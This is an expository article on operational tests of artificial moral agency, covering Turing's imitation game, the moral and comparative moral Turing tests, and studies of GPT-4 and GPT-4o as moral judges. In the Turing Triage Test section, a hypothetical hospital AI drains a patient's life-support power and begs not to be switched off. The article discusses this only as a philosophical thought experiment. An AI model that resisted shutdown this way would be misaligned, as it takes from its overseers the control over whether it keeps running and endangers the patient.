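# Operational tests of artificial moral agency and whether they can be revised

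## Moral agency and what it means to test for it

An operational test of artificial moral agency specifies what a machine must do, and under what conditions, to count as a moral agent. The model for such tests is Alan Turing's 1950 proposal about whether machines can think. Researchers have since built moral versions of it and have recently given them to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) observe that increasingly autonomous machines now work in transport, healthcare, law and the military. They argue that the more such machines can do on their own, the more urgent it is to decide how far people should treat them as moral agents.

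### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held to moral standards for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. An ordinary adult is both. An infant is only a patient, because hurting a baby is wrong but nobody thinks a baby behaves badly by crying at night. A dog is also only a patient. Its owner wrongs it by starving it, but the dog does nothing immoral when it steals food.

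Philosophers have no agreed definition of a moral agent, but Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, identifies three features that existing definitions tend to share. Moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong. Other people expect them to meet moral standards. They are also responsible for what they do, so it is appropriate to praise or blame them. Brey's example is a person who finds a wallet, weighs whether to keep it, concludes that taking it to the police is right, forms the intention to do so, and does it. People who keep the wallet are still moral agents, because the expectation concerns what they ought to do and they were capable of meeting it.

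All this presupposes that the finder *acts*, which is more than behaving. If John drinks milk because he fears he is dehydrating and believes milk will help, his fear and belief explain what he does, whereas sand blowing into his eye is enough to explain a blink. Philosophers call fears, beliefs and desires intentional states, meaning mental states directed at something beyond themselves. On the usual account, which Brey describes, behaviour is action only if it results from such states. Much of the argument about machines is over whether their outputs are actions or only behaviour.

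A machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, or the reverse. Some ethical theories link the two by holding that a being matters morally because it is a moral agent, but Behdadi and Munthe do not assume this. Without that assumption, a machine could pass every test of agency and still not be something that people can wrong. Some writers also use "artificial moral agent" more loosely, for any machine built to make moral decisions. A robot vacuum cleaner programmed to steer round ladybirds may qualify in that sense, but calling it a moral agent in this way does not imply that it is to blame for any it hits. Here the phrase means a machine that is a moral agent in the full sense, or that someone has proposed as one.

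### Two views of what agency takes

On what philosophers in this debate call the standard view, a machine must have certain mental capacities to be a moral agent: rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that machine. Behdadi and Munthe take the philosopher Deborah Johnson as the view's main proponent. In a 2006 paper, she set four conditions for moral agency: the entity causes a physical event with its body; it has an internal state, made up of its own desires, beliefs and other intentional states, that amounts to a reason for acting; that state directly causes the event; and the event has some morally important effect. She argues that computers lack the required internal state, and that no resemblance between their behaviour and human action can make up for this. She adds that however independently a computer behaves,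 it remains the product of human decisions, and its designers put there any intentionality it has.

Functionalists regard suitable behaviour as moral agency itself, whereas defenders of the standard view regard it as an outward indicator of agency. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders gave the best-known version of the functionalist view in 2004. They require that an entity interact with its environment, be able to change itself and its interactions without immediate outside influence, and be able to adjust how it makes those changes in light of how its interactions turn out. None of these conditions refers to a mental state. Whether something meets them depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of observable features used to describe a system for a given purpose. If moral agents are described in enough human detail, only adult humans will fit the description,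 but other things may also fit a coarser one.

Suppose a program allocates hospital beds, rewrites some of its own rules overnight, and changes how it rewrites them when patients do badly. It seems to satisfy all three of the functionalist conditions. On Johnson's view, if the program doesn't believe or want anything, the harm from a bad allocation is not something it did in the sense moral agency requires. Floridi and Sanders reply that we have no direct access to other people's mental states either, and that we ascribe agency to one another based on what we can observe. Whether that reply succeeds, and whether moral agency requires consciousness in particular, are questions that need a longer discussion.

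According to Behdadi and Munthe, Johansson took an intermediate position in 2010, accepting that moral agency may need beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness, but proposing that people should treat whatever shows the usual observable signs of these states *as if* it had them. This keeps the standard view's meaning of "moral agent" and changes only the rule for applying the term. So someone can use a behavioural test without being a functionalist, but they need to know what they are using it for.

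### Defining a thing by a procedure

An operational definition defines a term by a procedure and the result that counts as satisfying it. For example, in 1812 the geologist Friedrich Mohs ranked the hardness of minerals by which could scratch which. Quartz counts as harder than calcite because it leaves a scratch when drawn across it. People can apply this definition correctly with little practice and no knowledge of crystal structure.

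*Operationism*, a set of teaching notes on the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, gives the example of defining an acid as a liquid that turns blue litmus paper red. Any such definition must use a procedure that any competent observer can carry out, and the result must not depend on who does so. Litmus and scratch tests meet both requirements easily. A moral test whose result is a human judge's opinion of a machine's answers has more trouble with the second, since two judges may disagree about the same answer.

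A scratch test for hardness can be understood in two ways. One is to say that being harder than calcite just means being able to scratch it, so it makes no sense to ask whether the test gets hardness right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) makes the general point that if a method of measurement defines a concept, and the concept has no further meaning, the method is automatically valid. The other is to treat the scratch as evidence of something else, such as how strongly the material holds together at the molecular level, in which case the test can be wrong. Engineers also measure hardness by pressing a point into a surface or bouncing a weight off it. If the methods gave conflicting results for a sample, someone who took them all as evidence would have to ask which of them was wrong.

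Scientists have often used operational definitions only to pick out indicators. The psychologist Edward Tolman defined hunger in his rats operationally as time since last feeding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not deny that hunger was a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment. If hunger simply is time since feeding, a sick rat that has gone twelve hours without food and wants none is still hungry, which is a paradox or at least a very odd way of talking. There is no paradox if the hours are only an indicator. The historian of psychology Uljana Feest accordingly reads such definitions as partial and temporary statements of which indicators a scientist is relying on.

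A behavioural criterion is a condition that one can check from what a system says and does, without looking inside it. A functionalist can offer such a criterion as an account of what moral agency is, while a defender of the standard view can use the same questions and pass mark but treat a pass as a sign of capacities distinct from the behaviour itself.

Tests also differ in what can be concluded from a pass or a failure. A necessary condition for a property is one that everything with the property must meet; a sufficient condition is one that guarantees the property. A definition normally supplies both, but many useful tests supply only a sufficient condition. Passing such a test establishes the property, but failing it shows nothing. For example, swimming across a lake proves that a person can swim, but someone who stays on the bank may also be able to swim. When a test gives only evidence,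 a pass makes the property more likely, by an amount that depends on how easily something without the property could have passed.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He declines to answer it by examining how people use the words, which he says would turn the matter into an opinion poll, and replaces it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typewritten messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

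The interrogator may raise almost any subject. Turing's sample exchanges include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines, a chess problem, and an addition, 34957 plus 70764, to which the player answers 105621 after half a minute. The correct total is 105721. Such a mistake suits the game, because quick, faultless arithmetic would give a machine away. Turing considered the objection that a machine might lose because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. The game is therefore a sufficiency test. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, infers that it cannot be a definition of thinking, and quotes Turing's 1952 remark that he did not want to give one.

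Turing also did not say exactly what counts as a pass. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Some later writers take this as the pass mark. Others, Proudfoot reports, require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and still others compare its record with that of the man who pretends to be a woman. A machine that fooled 35 per cent of interrogators would pass under the first rule but not the second.

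People have also disagreed for seventy years about why success in Turing's imitation game should show anything. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, separates a behaviourist reading, an inductive reading, and her own response-dependence reading. These are rival interpretations of Turing, but for moral agency they are more useful as three kinds of test. One can apply all three to the "moral Turing test" that Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had introduced by 2000.

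On the behaviourist reading of Turing's test, thinking is nothing more than behaving as a thinker does. Ned Block described the test's conception of intelligence as a disposition to give sensible verbal responses to whatever one hears. He also gave the most famous counterexample, a machine that merely looks up its replies in an immense table of stored conversations. Proudfoot objects that the game measures the interrogator's response when a behaviourist should want to measure the machine, and that a fooled interrogator may only be gullible. Repeating the game with many interrogators would deal with the odd gullible one, but not with a weakness that all of them share. Applied to morality, the behaviourist reading is the most austere form of functionalism. It counts anything that reliably gives the right sort of moral answers as a moral agent, and leaves no further fact for a sceptic to appeal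 to. Block concedes that a table covering unrestricted conversation would be too vast to exist, but one covering forty fixed moral dilemmas would fit on a few sheets of paper, so his counterexample is a more serious threat to a moral test of that kind than to Turing's.

The inductive reading, which goes back to James Moor, treats success as evidence of thought. We credit other people with thought because it is part of our best explanation of what they do, and a machine that passed a rigorous test would give us similar grounds. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* notes that an attraction of this reading is that the verdict can be revised, since a brilliant performance in one game does not oblige us to ignore poor performances in later ones. The reading has difficulty as an account of Turing's own view, because in a 1952 radio discussion he agreed with a colleague that the test does not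 allow anyone to look behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method. Testers of moral agency need not accept this rule. If agency consists in intentions and understanding, as the standard view holds, a pass raises the probability that they are present, and later examination of how the machine reached its answers could lower it.

Proudfoot starts from a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept. He wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing, so one person may find intelligence in a machine where another, who has worked out its rules, finds none. Proudfoot compares this to a theory of colour on which a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. On her reading of Turing, a computer thinks if, in the actual world and in an unrestricted game,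 it *appears* intelligent to an average interrogator. She also reads him as holding that a machine that has had a suitable education acts freely if it appears to be the origin of its actions to a teacher ignorant of its inner workings. Since free will is one of the standard view's requirements for moral agency, part of moral agency would then lie in the machine's relations with the people around it rather than in the machine itself.

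A response-dependent test of moral agency would then count a machine as a moral agent if it appeared to be one to suitable judges in suitable conditions. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which judges and conditions are suitable. Turing specified an average interrogator, which excludes experts on machines. Average judges are much less clearly the right ones for moral questions, because people differ in experience and prejudice. A jury that had always denied that some group of humans could make moral judgements would be bad at detecting that ability in anything else. The test also implies that if the judges' attitudes shifted over a generation, a machine could become a moral agent, or cease to be one, without itself changing.

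Many philosophers would reject any purely behavioural test. Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes it as conventional wisdom that passing the Turing test is not sufficient for intelligence. The arguments for this all depend on identifying something beyond behaviour that intelligence logically requires, and Johnson's argument about moral agency has the same form. Yet Shieber also reports an overwhelming sense that if a machine passed the full test, only orneriness would lead us to deny that it was intelligent. It is less clear that people would feel the same about blaming a machine that passed a behavioural test of moral agency.

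Turing thought the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he predicted that by the end of the twentieth century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The meaning of "moral agent" might change in the same way, and it might be right or wrong to accept that change. Anyone who proposes a test of moral agency therefore has to say what should count as passing, and whether we may revise that standard once there are machines that pass.

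## How the moral Turing test works

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a threshold for moral agency. Allen began by asking whether a computer could calculate what ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's recommend. Grading such a computer requires knowing the right answers, but moral philosophers disagree about them and are unlikely to agree soon. Kant held that lying is wrong even when it does some good, whereas Bentham judged actions by the happiness they produce.

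In the moral Turing test (MTT), a judge questions an unseen human and an unseen machine in writing, as in Turing's original test, but only about morality. The judge might ask whether it is wrong to read a teenager's diary, and then whether it matters that the teenager has stopped eating. At the end the judge says which of the two is the machine. If judges can't do this more accurately than they would by guessing, the machine is a moral agent by this criterion. The test doesn't need a marking scheme that settles whether reading the diary is right, because the machine only has to answer as a person might, and people's answers vary.

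### From conversation to comparison

One drawback of this test is that it depends heavily on talk. A farmhand who pulls a stranger out of a river may be unable to say much about why he did it, while a hypocrite can explain at length why one should. A follower of Bentham will care mainly that the stranger was rescued, but a follower of Kant might mind the emphasis on talk less, because Kant cared about the principle behind an action, and asking people is one way to learn their principles.

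Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore described another version, intended to shift attention from conversation to action. Judges read pairs of descriptions of morally significant things that a human and a machine have actually done, with every reference that would show which is which removed. The machine fails if judges can identify it more often than they would by chance.

An editor can't always remove those references without also removing facts that bear on how good the action was. Suppose a firefighter and a fireproof robot each carry a child out of a burning house. "The agent went into the fire and brought the child out" is true of both, but it omits the firefighter's risk of death, which is much of what people admire in the rescue. If the description mentions that risk, the judge can tell which agent is the robot.

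Allen, Varner and Zinser saw a different problem. A machine might be recognisable because it consistently acts *better* than a human would in the same situation. If every human in the sample keeps the extra change when a cashier makes a mistake, and the machine always hands it back, judges will soon learn to spot the machine, and it will fail a test of moral agency because of its honesty. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* suggests that the problem is a practical one. Its American participants rated the moral evaluations of GPT-4, a language model, above those of other people on almost every dimension, and could also tell better than chance which ones came from a computer.

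The comparative moral Turing test (cMTT) changes the judge's task from identifying the machine to saying whether one of the two agents is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges do not report it as the less moral agent. It can therefore pass even if they recognise it as the machine or think it is more moral than the other agent.

Asking judges which of two answers is less moral brings back some of the disagreement that the MTT was meant to avoid. Judges need a moral standard to answer that question, but not to guess which speaker is a machine. A machine that urges dinner guests to refuse the beef may do badly with a panel of cattle farmers and well with a panel of vegans. The result also depends on who the human is, since almost any machine will look respectable beside someone who steals from his family.

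### The two pass rules in numbers

Suppose that judges make *n* judgments in all, and that in *c* of them they correctly pick out the machine. A judge who guesses between two candidates will be right half the time, so the rule for the MTT is that the machine passes if *c/n* is not reliably above 1/2. For the cMTT, let *w* be the number of judgments on which the machine is the less moral of the pair. The machine passes if *w/n* is not reliably above 1/2. (If judges may call a pair equal, the simplest course is to leave those judgments out of *n*.)

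In an invented case, a human and a machine are asked what they would do if they had promised to feed a neighbour's cat, forgotten for two days, and found the cat in good health. The human replies, "Say nothing and buy the cat some nice fish." The machine replies, "I'd tell her. She may ask me again, and she should know what happened last time." A hundred judges read both replies. Of these, 81 correctly identify the machine, so *c/n* is 0.81 and the machine fails the MTT. Only 22 think the machine's reply is the less moral one, so *w/n* is 0.22 and the machine passes the cMTT.

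Conversely, a machine can pass the MTT and fail the cMTT. Suppose another machine replies, "Say nothing, and if she asks why he's thin, tell her he was off his food." Fifty of the hundred judges identify it correctly, the number expected from guessing, so it passes the MTT. But sixty-eight think its reply is worse than the human's, so it fails the cMTT. Each test therefore passes some machines that the other fails, which means the cMTT is not just a more lenient form of the MTT.

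Both rules depend heavily on the word "reliably". With a hundred judgments, pure guessing produces fifty-nine or more correct identifications about 4 per cent of the time, so under the common 5 per cent cut-off the machine would fail at fifty-nine. A machine that judges identify 56 per cent of the time would pass. With a thousand judgments the cut-off falls to about 527, and the same machine, now identified 560 times, would fail. Because a machine that judges can distinguish is more likely to pass a small experiment, anyone who reports a pass should also report how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

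The MTT rule also gives an odd result at the other extreme. If only twenty of a hundred judges identify the machine correctly, it passes under a literal reading of the rule. Yet the judges as a group can clearly distinguish it from a person, even though most think the machine is the human.

A further difficulty for the cMTT is that an average can hide one very bad answer. Suppose a machine answers ten questions, and a hundred judges compare each answer with a human's. On nine questions, only thirty judges find the machine less moral, but on the tenth it recommends leaving a lost child by the roadside, and ninety-five do. The machine is judged less moral in 365 of 1,000 comparisons, or 36.5 per cent, so it passes comfortably, although most people would not want it to look after a child. One remedy is to require a pass on every question separately. But a machine that judges find exactly as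 moral as the human would then have about a 36 per cent chance of failing at least one of the ten by bad luck, and so would a second human who took its place. Neither scoring method takes account of how much worse an answer is, which matters when the answer could endanger a child.

### What the comparison measures

Moral agents can behave badly. A thief who lost a cMTT to a saint would still be a moral agent. The cMTT measures moral performance, which is how well a participant produces morally acceptable outputs, for whatever reason. It solves the problem of the machine that is too good by comparing how good two participants are, but this doesn't answer the original question of whether the machine is a moral agent at all.

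Allen later wrote that this makes little difference to engineers. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, part of a 2011 online discussion, he quoted a passage from *Moral Machines*, his book with Wendell Wallach, arguing that people need advanced robots to act as much like moral agents as possible, whether or not they are genuine ones. Anyone who shares this aim can use the cMTT to check quality and leave the philosophical question open. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, replying to Allen, was prepared to ask for even less. He thought a machine needs to choose what a wise or virtuous person would choose, but needn't share that person's regret about the duties left undone. A judge could ask about the missing regret in conversation, but would hardly notice it when reading descriptions of actions.

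Wallach and Allen saw a danger in calling a machine a moral agent, because its designers and users may be tempted to blame it when something goes wrong. They reply that even among humans, one person's moral agency doesn't excuse another. Someone who hires a contract killer can't escape blame by pointing out that the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. If they are right, a company whose machine passes a moral Turing test is as responsible for what it sells as it was before.

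### Talking about morality and acting morally

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, argue that neither version of the MTT tests moral action. They distinguish performing a morally relevant action from attributing a moral predicate, which means calling an action right or wrong. Suppose a judge describes several occasions on which a Mr X lied, and the machine replies that he acted wrongly each time. This shows that the machine can classify lies as wrong, but not whether it lies itself. Similarly, a person can correctly say that it is good to help others without ever helping anyone. Thomas and Hussain add this distinction to an earlier criticism by Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who also wanted tests to concentrate on morally significant actions.

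The objection seems right against the conversational version, though talking is sometimes a way of acting. A chatbot that tells a man he can stop taking his heart pills, for example, may kill him. But a judge's questions in the MTT will often be about imaginary people, and nobody's health depends on the answers. A tester could partly meet the objection by looking at conversations in which somebody relies on what the machine tells them.

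The objection is weaker against the version that uses descriptions. Thomas and Hussain say that a description cannot guarantee that an agent is performing the action. That would be a serious problem if the machine supplied stories about itself, but Allen, Varner and Zinser specified descriptions of *actual* actions. A jury also relies on descriptions of what someone did, and it is still judging the person's conduct rather than their conversational skills. Thomas and Hussain end by describing a procedure in which the interrogator gives descriptions to the participants and asks the machine to apply moral predicates to them. In the 2000 proposal, the judge instead reads descriptions of the machine's own conduct.

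The descriptive version does test action, but it can be no better than the record of actions behind it, and somebody still has to choose which of those actions to describe. A machine that has behaved well twice and badly fifty times will look excellent if the judge reads only about the two good actions. A random sample from a complete record would be fairer, though it would consist largely of dull actions and might miss a rare disaster.

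### Whether a pass is enough

*The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn 2024) defends the MTT as a "good sufficiency test" for whether an artificial intelligence can act morally. Failing a sufficiency test doesn't show that a machine can't act morally, so many of the difficulties about failing no longer matter. For example, a machine may fail because judges recognise it by its overly good conduct, its perfect spelling, or its refusal to make up a childhood when asked about one. Someone who accepts Bohn's position therefore doesn't need the cMTT to deal with virtuous machines that fail the MTT.

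Only a machine that passes without acting morally can then refute a strict claim of sufficiency, and one such machine is enough. Whether such a machine is possible depends on which reading of Turing's test is applied to morality. A thorough enough test could guarantee agency on the behaviourist reading or on Proudfoot's response-dependence reading, but on the inductive reading even an excellent performance could mislead. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) describes the MTT more cautiously, as a test in which success suggests "a degree of moral agency". This claim is considerably weaker than Bohn's and easier to defend.

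Proudfoot replied to Bohn later in 2024 in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn answered with the three-page *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). There is at least one reason to think that sufficiency is harder to defend for the moral test than for Turing's. An interrogator in Turing's game can move from a sonnet to a chess problem to a sum, and a machine that copes with all of them has demonstrated a wide range of abilities. The MTT leaves out most of that range. Its judges must do no better than chance, which is a stricter pass mark than the 70 per cent that some writers take from Turing's prediction, but they have far less evidence to judge from.

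The conversation can probe more deeply while staying on moral questions. A system built for one setting may talk sensibly about consent to surgery but poorly about whether a soldier should obey an order, and a judge is much more likely to discover this in an afternoon than in five minutes. Defenders of sufficiency therefore have reason to insist on long conversations and persistent judges. But judges can try only a finite number of cases, and a strict guarantee would have to cover the cases they didn't think of.

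Other philosophers would give up the single pass mark. *When is any agent a moral agent?* connects moral agency with the contexts in which it is appropriate to hold an agent responsible for its actions and their consequences. It rejects the MTT as a litmus test and suggests mapping the nature and extent of an agent's moral agency instead. The map would use tools from conceptual spaces theory, which represents concepts as regions in a space of measurable qualities. This has some appeal for a machine that is reliable on questions about surgery but very poor on questions about soldiers, since neither "pass" nor "fail" describes it well. But a hospital with such a map would still have to decide how much agency the machine needs before the hospital may blame it for anything.

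### The Turing Triage Test

In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), Robert Sparrow proposed a test for when a machine would have moral standing comparable to a person's. The test resembles the MTT, but it concerns machines as moral patients rather than as moral agents. Sparrow allows that moral standing comes in degrees, with fish having less than dogs and dogs less than apes, but his test is for the level that people grant to a normal adult human.

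He asks the reader to imagine being the senior medical officer of a hospital after a fire has cut off its power. Two patients are on life support, and soon there will be enough electricity for only one. If the officer doesn't choose, both will die. The hospital also has an artificial intelligence that helps with diagnosis, and it talks so well that people on the telephone can't tell it from a human. It advises on which patient is more likely to recover. The officer chooses, and one patient dies.

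Then the machine's battery begins to fail, and it starts to draw on the power that keeps the surviving patient alive. Switching it off would fuse its circuit boards and destroy it, and it begs the officer not to. The alternative is to cut off the patient's power. Sparrow stipulates that no other lives depend on the decision. The patient isn't a doctor whom others need, and the hospital can manage without the machine until it finds another source of advice. The only relevant difference between the patient and the machine is therefore their moral status.

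The machine passes if this second choice is a dilemma of the same character and roughly the same difficulty as the choice between the two patients. There must be good grounds on either side, so that it would sometimes be legitimate to save the machine and let the patient die. Unlike the MTT's pass rule, this one does not reduce to a proportion of judgments. If 60 per cent of medical officers saved the machine, Sparrow would still ask whether they were right to. His test is therefore less operational than the MTT, because applying it requires a moral judgment about the choice itself, on which competent observers may disagree.

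The two tests can give opposite results. A baby would do very badly in a conversation about ethics but would pass the triage test easily, because if the second choice were between the adult patient and a baby on life support, it would be a terrible dilemma. The hospital's machine could outperform every doctor in the building on the cMTT, and it might still be obvious that the officer should switch it off. But failing the triage test doesn't show that a machine has no moral standing. A dog would presumably fail if the alternative were a human patient, yet people can still wrong a dog.

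Sparrow uses the test to argue against an influential account of personhood, which he associates with Peter Singer among others. On this account, personhood depends on cognitive capacities such as self-consciousness, reasoning and having projects of one's own. If engineers can build machines with these capacities, they can probably build machines with more of them than any human has. Such machines would pass the triage test, and might have a better claim to the electricity than the patient. Sparrow regards this conclusion as absurd and so rejects the account. Philosophers who hold the account may disagree, because they already accept that it can sometimes be right to save an adult chimpanzee rather than a brain-damaged human baby, and they may say something similar about machines.

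Sparrow holds that the concept of a person is tied to a network of responses such as remorse, grief and sympathy. The choice between the two patients may haunt the officer for years, and a machine has the standing of a person only if destroying it could reasonably haunt someone in the same way. He concludes that machines will not pass until they have bodies and faces as expressive as human ones. This requirement needs careful handling, since nobody thinks that a patient whose face is paralysed by illness has a weaker claim to the electricity. It also reverses Turing's procedure, which hides the players so that their bodies cannot influence the interrogator. In a later essay, *Can machines be people*, Sparrow suggests that machines would have to be capable of much richer and subtler relationships than Turing's original test involved before they could be persons.

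## What happened when language models took the moral Turing test

Nobody seems to have run the moral Turing test systematically for more than twenty years after Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed it. Eyal Aharoni of Georgia State University and eight colleagues were the first to do so, and published *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* in 2024. They tested GPT-4 on versions of the MTT and the cMTT, using the same answers and judges for both, and it failed the MTT but passed the cMTT.

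### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

Aharoni and colleagues used ten short descriptions of somebody breaking a rule. Five described moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and used the answers that trained raters thought best. They gave GPT-4 the same questions and kept its first reply to each. On the robbery, the chosen student complained that the man had taken a hard-working person's money "just to feed his addiction", while GPT-4 referred to "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy".

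The judges were a sample of American adults representative of the country by age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 64 didn't finish. The abstract gives the sample size as 299, the number who finished, but the analysis excludes 13 of them who failed a check on attention or comprehension, leaving 286.

Judges first rated the two answers to each question side by side, without being told that a computer had written any of them. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which responder was more virtuous and which response they agreed with more, and could say that they had no preference. Choosing the machine's answer counted as −1 and choosing the student's as +1, so over ten pairs a judge's score on any one question could run from −10 to +10. The median for overall quality, averaged across the ten questions, was −1.40. The typical judge therefore chose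 the machine only one or two times more often, out of ten, than the student. The paper calls this effect large, which fits how consistently judges leaned the same way, but the typical lean was small.

GPT-4's lead was widest for intelligence, with a median of −3, followed by rationality and agreement at −2. The median was −1 for virtue, trustworthiness, fairness and being a better person. There was no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 did best on a quality that isn't especially moral, though it also did well enough on virtue to pass the cMTT.

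Before the second part, the researchers asked the judges who they thought had written the answers. Only seven of the 286 suggested a machine, and 153 said undergraduates. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in every pair, and asked the judges to identify it. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but the median judge got seven out of ten right, and 80.1 per cent were right more than half the time. If everyone had guessed at random, about 38 per cent would have been right that often. Correct identifications ranged from 58 per cent, for a case about setting a fire, to 82 per cent, for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. The average over the ten cases was about 71 per cent, close to the 70 per cent in Turing's prediction, although his interrogators were supposed to have a conversation.

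The paper reports no reliable recognition on the fire case because the researchers used a stricter cut-off to allow for testing ten cases at once. Under the ordinary 5 per cent cut-off, GPT-4 would have failed all ten.

### Why the judges could tell

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that judges may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers were too good, which is the problem that led to the cMTT. Their figures offer little support for this. Judges preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on the moral wrongs (a median of −0.90) than on the breaches of convention (−0.40), so if quality were the clue, they should have recognised it more easily on the moral wrongs. They did slightly worse there, identifying it about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent on the breaches of convention. Ten cases are too few to refute the suggestion, but wording and length could also have identified GPT-4.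 When the researchers asked how the answers differed, 70 per cent of judges mentioned word choice and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, even after an instruction to keep them short, while the students' averaged 324.

Length and vocabulary could also have raised the blind ratings, which would be more damaging. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes GPT-4's apparent moral advantage to style. "Personal autonomy" does suggest more thought about robbery than "feed his addiction" does. Aharoni and colleagues had accepted that style and content are hard to separate, since people infer a writer's meaning from word choice.

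The experiment also differed from a full MTT in two ways. Judges couldn't question either party, and a conversation would probably have given them more chances to catch the machine. But the researchers didn't instruct GPT-4 to pass for a human, and it might have fooled more people if they had asked it to write like a student in a hurry. The result therefore doesn't settle whether GPT-4 would have passed the test that Allen, Varner and Zinser described.

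The cMTT result has different weaknesses. The test compared GPT-4 only with the best of 68 answers from an introductory course, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest that a harder test might use people trained in ethics. GPT-4 also had only to explain why other people's conduct was or wasn't wrong, so it passed a test of moral commentary.

### Harder dilemmas

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used 60 scenarios from earlier psychological research, many of which have no comfortable answer. Some were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Others were "personal", such as whether to stop the trolley by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. A third group involved no moral question. Thirty people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and the more advanced davinci-003, answered yes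 or no and gave a reason. Another 153 people then read the answers, guessed whether each came from a human or an AI, and said whether they agreed with it. The full series of experiments had 230 participants.

Judges, who earned a small bonus for each correct guess, were right 64 per cent of the time when the machine was davinci-002 and 71 per cent when it was davinci-003. Both models therefore failed the moral Turing test, and the more advanced one was, if anything, easier to spot.

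Judges agreed more with the humans on the questions with no moral content and more with the machines on the personal dilemmas. There was no reliable difference on the impersonal dilemmas. Of the two models, only davinci-003 had a statistically significant lead over the humans on the personal dilemmas.

Garcia and colleagues think judges may have preferred the machine's answers because people like deliberative reasoning when the stakes are high. Judges may also have simply agreed more with its yes-or-no verdicts, which made up half of each agreement score. Davinci-003 was less likely than the human volunteers to endorse sacrificing someone in a personal dilemma, and judges tended to disagree with answers that weighed costs against benefits. Opposing such sacrifices is popular and perhaps right, but a program that always answered "no" would give the same verdict.

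Judges also agreed less with answers they *believed* were machine-made, regardless of who had written them. Suspicion of machines may have made them disagree, but the disagreement may also have come first, because each judge had to guess the source. Someone who reads a repellent argument for pushing the man may decide that only a machine could have written it. Garcia and colleagues report that on the hardest dilemmas people tended to credit the acceptable answers to humans, often wrongly, which fits either explanation. To find out whether knowing the source changes people's opinions, an experimenter has to control who is told.

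### Against a professional ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, with advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had published in "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column in which he answers readers' moral questions. His answers set a much higher standard than an undergraduate's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, which describes the preprint, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and no less nuanced. In a separate study, raters also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people, though by small margins.

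The preprint's title claimed that GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist, but the published title sensibly makes the much weaker claim that it rivals one in *perceived* expertise. Most of the 900 participants had presumably never given ethical advice professionally, and readers who miss a subtle mistake won't lower their ratings for it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of the columns date from before GPT-4o's training data ends, so the model may already have seen Appiah's answers.

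Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch tried to meet both objections. They chose 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. The judges were 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 69 business students and 100 members of the public. Some judges rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice without knowing the source, and gave GPT-4 and Appiah similar marks. Others chose between the two, and preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time overall. The figure was 59.6 per cent among the public, 55.5 among the experts and 51.3 among the business students.

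Only 11 experts chose between answers, so their result is compatible with a true preference for the machine anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time. There is no sign that experts saw flaws in advice that the public liked, but a panel that small could easily have missed such a difference. The judges were also choosing the more *useful* advice, which may not be the more moral advice. Someone with few scruples might give very useful help to a letter-writer who wants to skip her sister's wedding.

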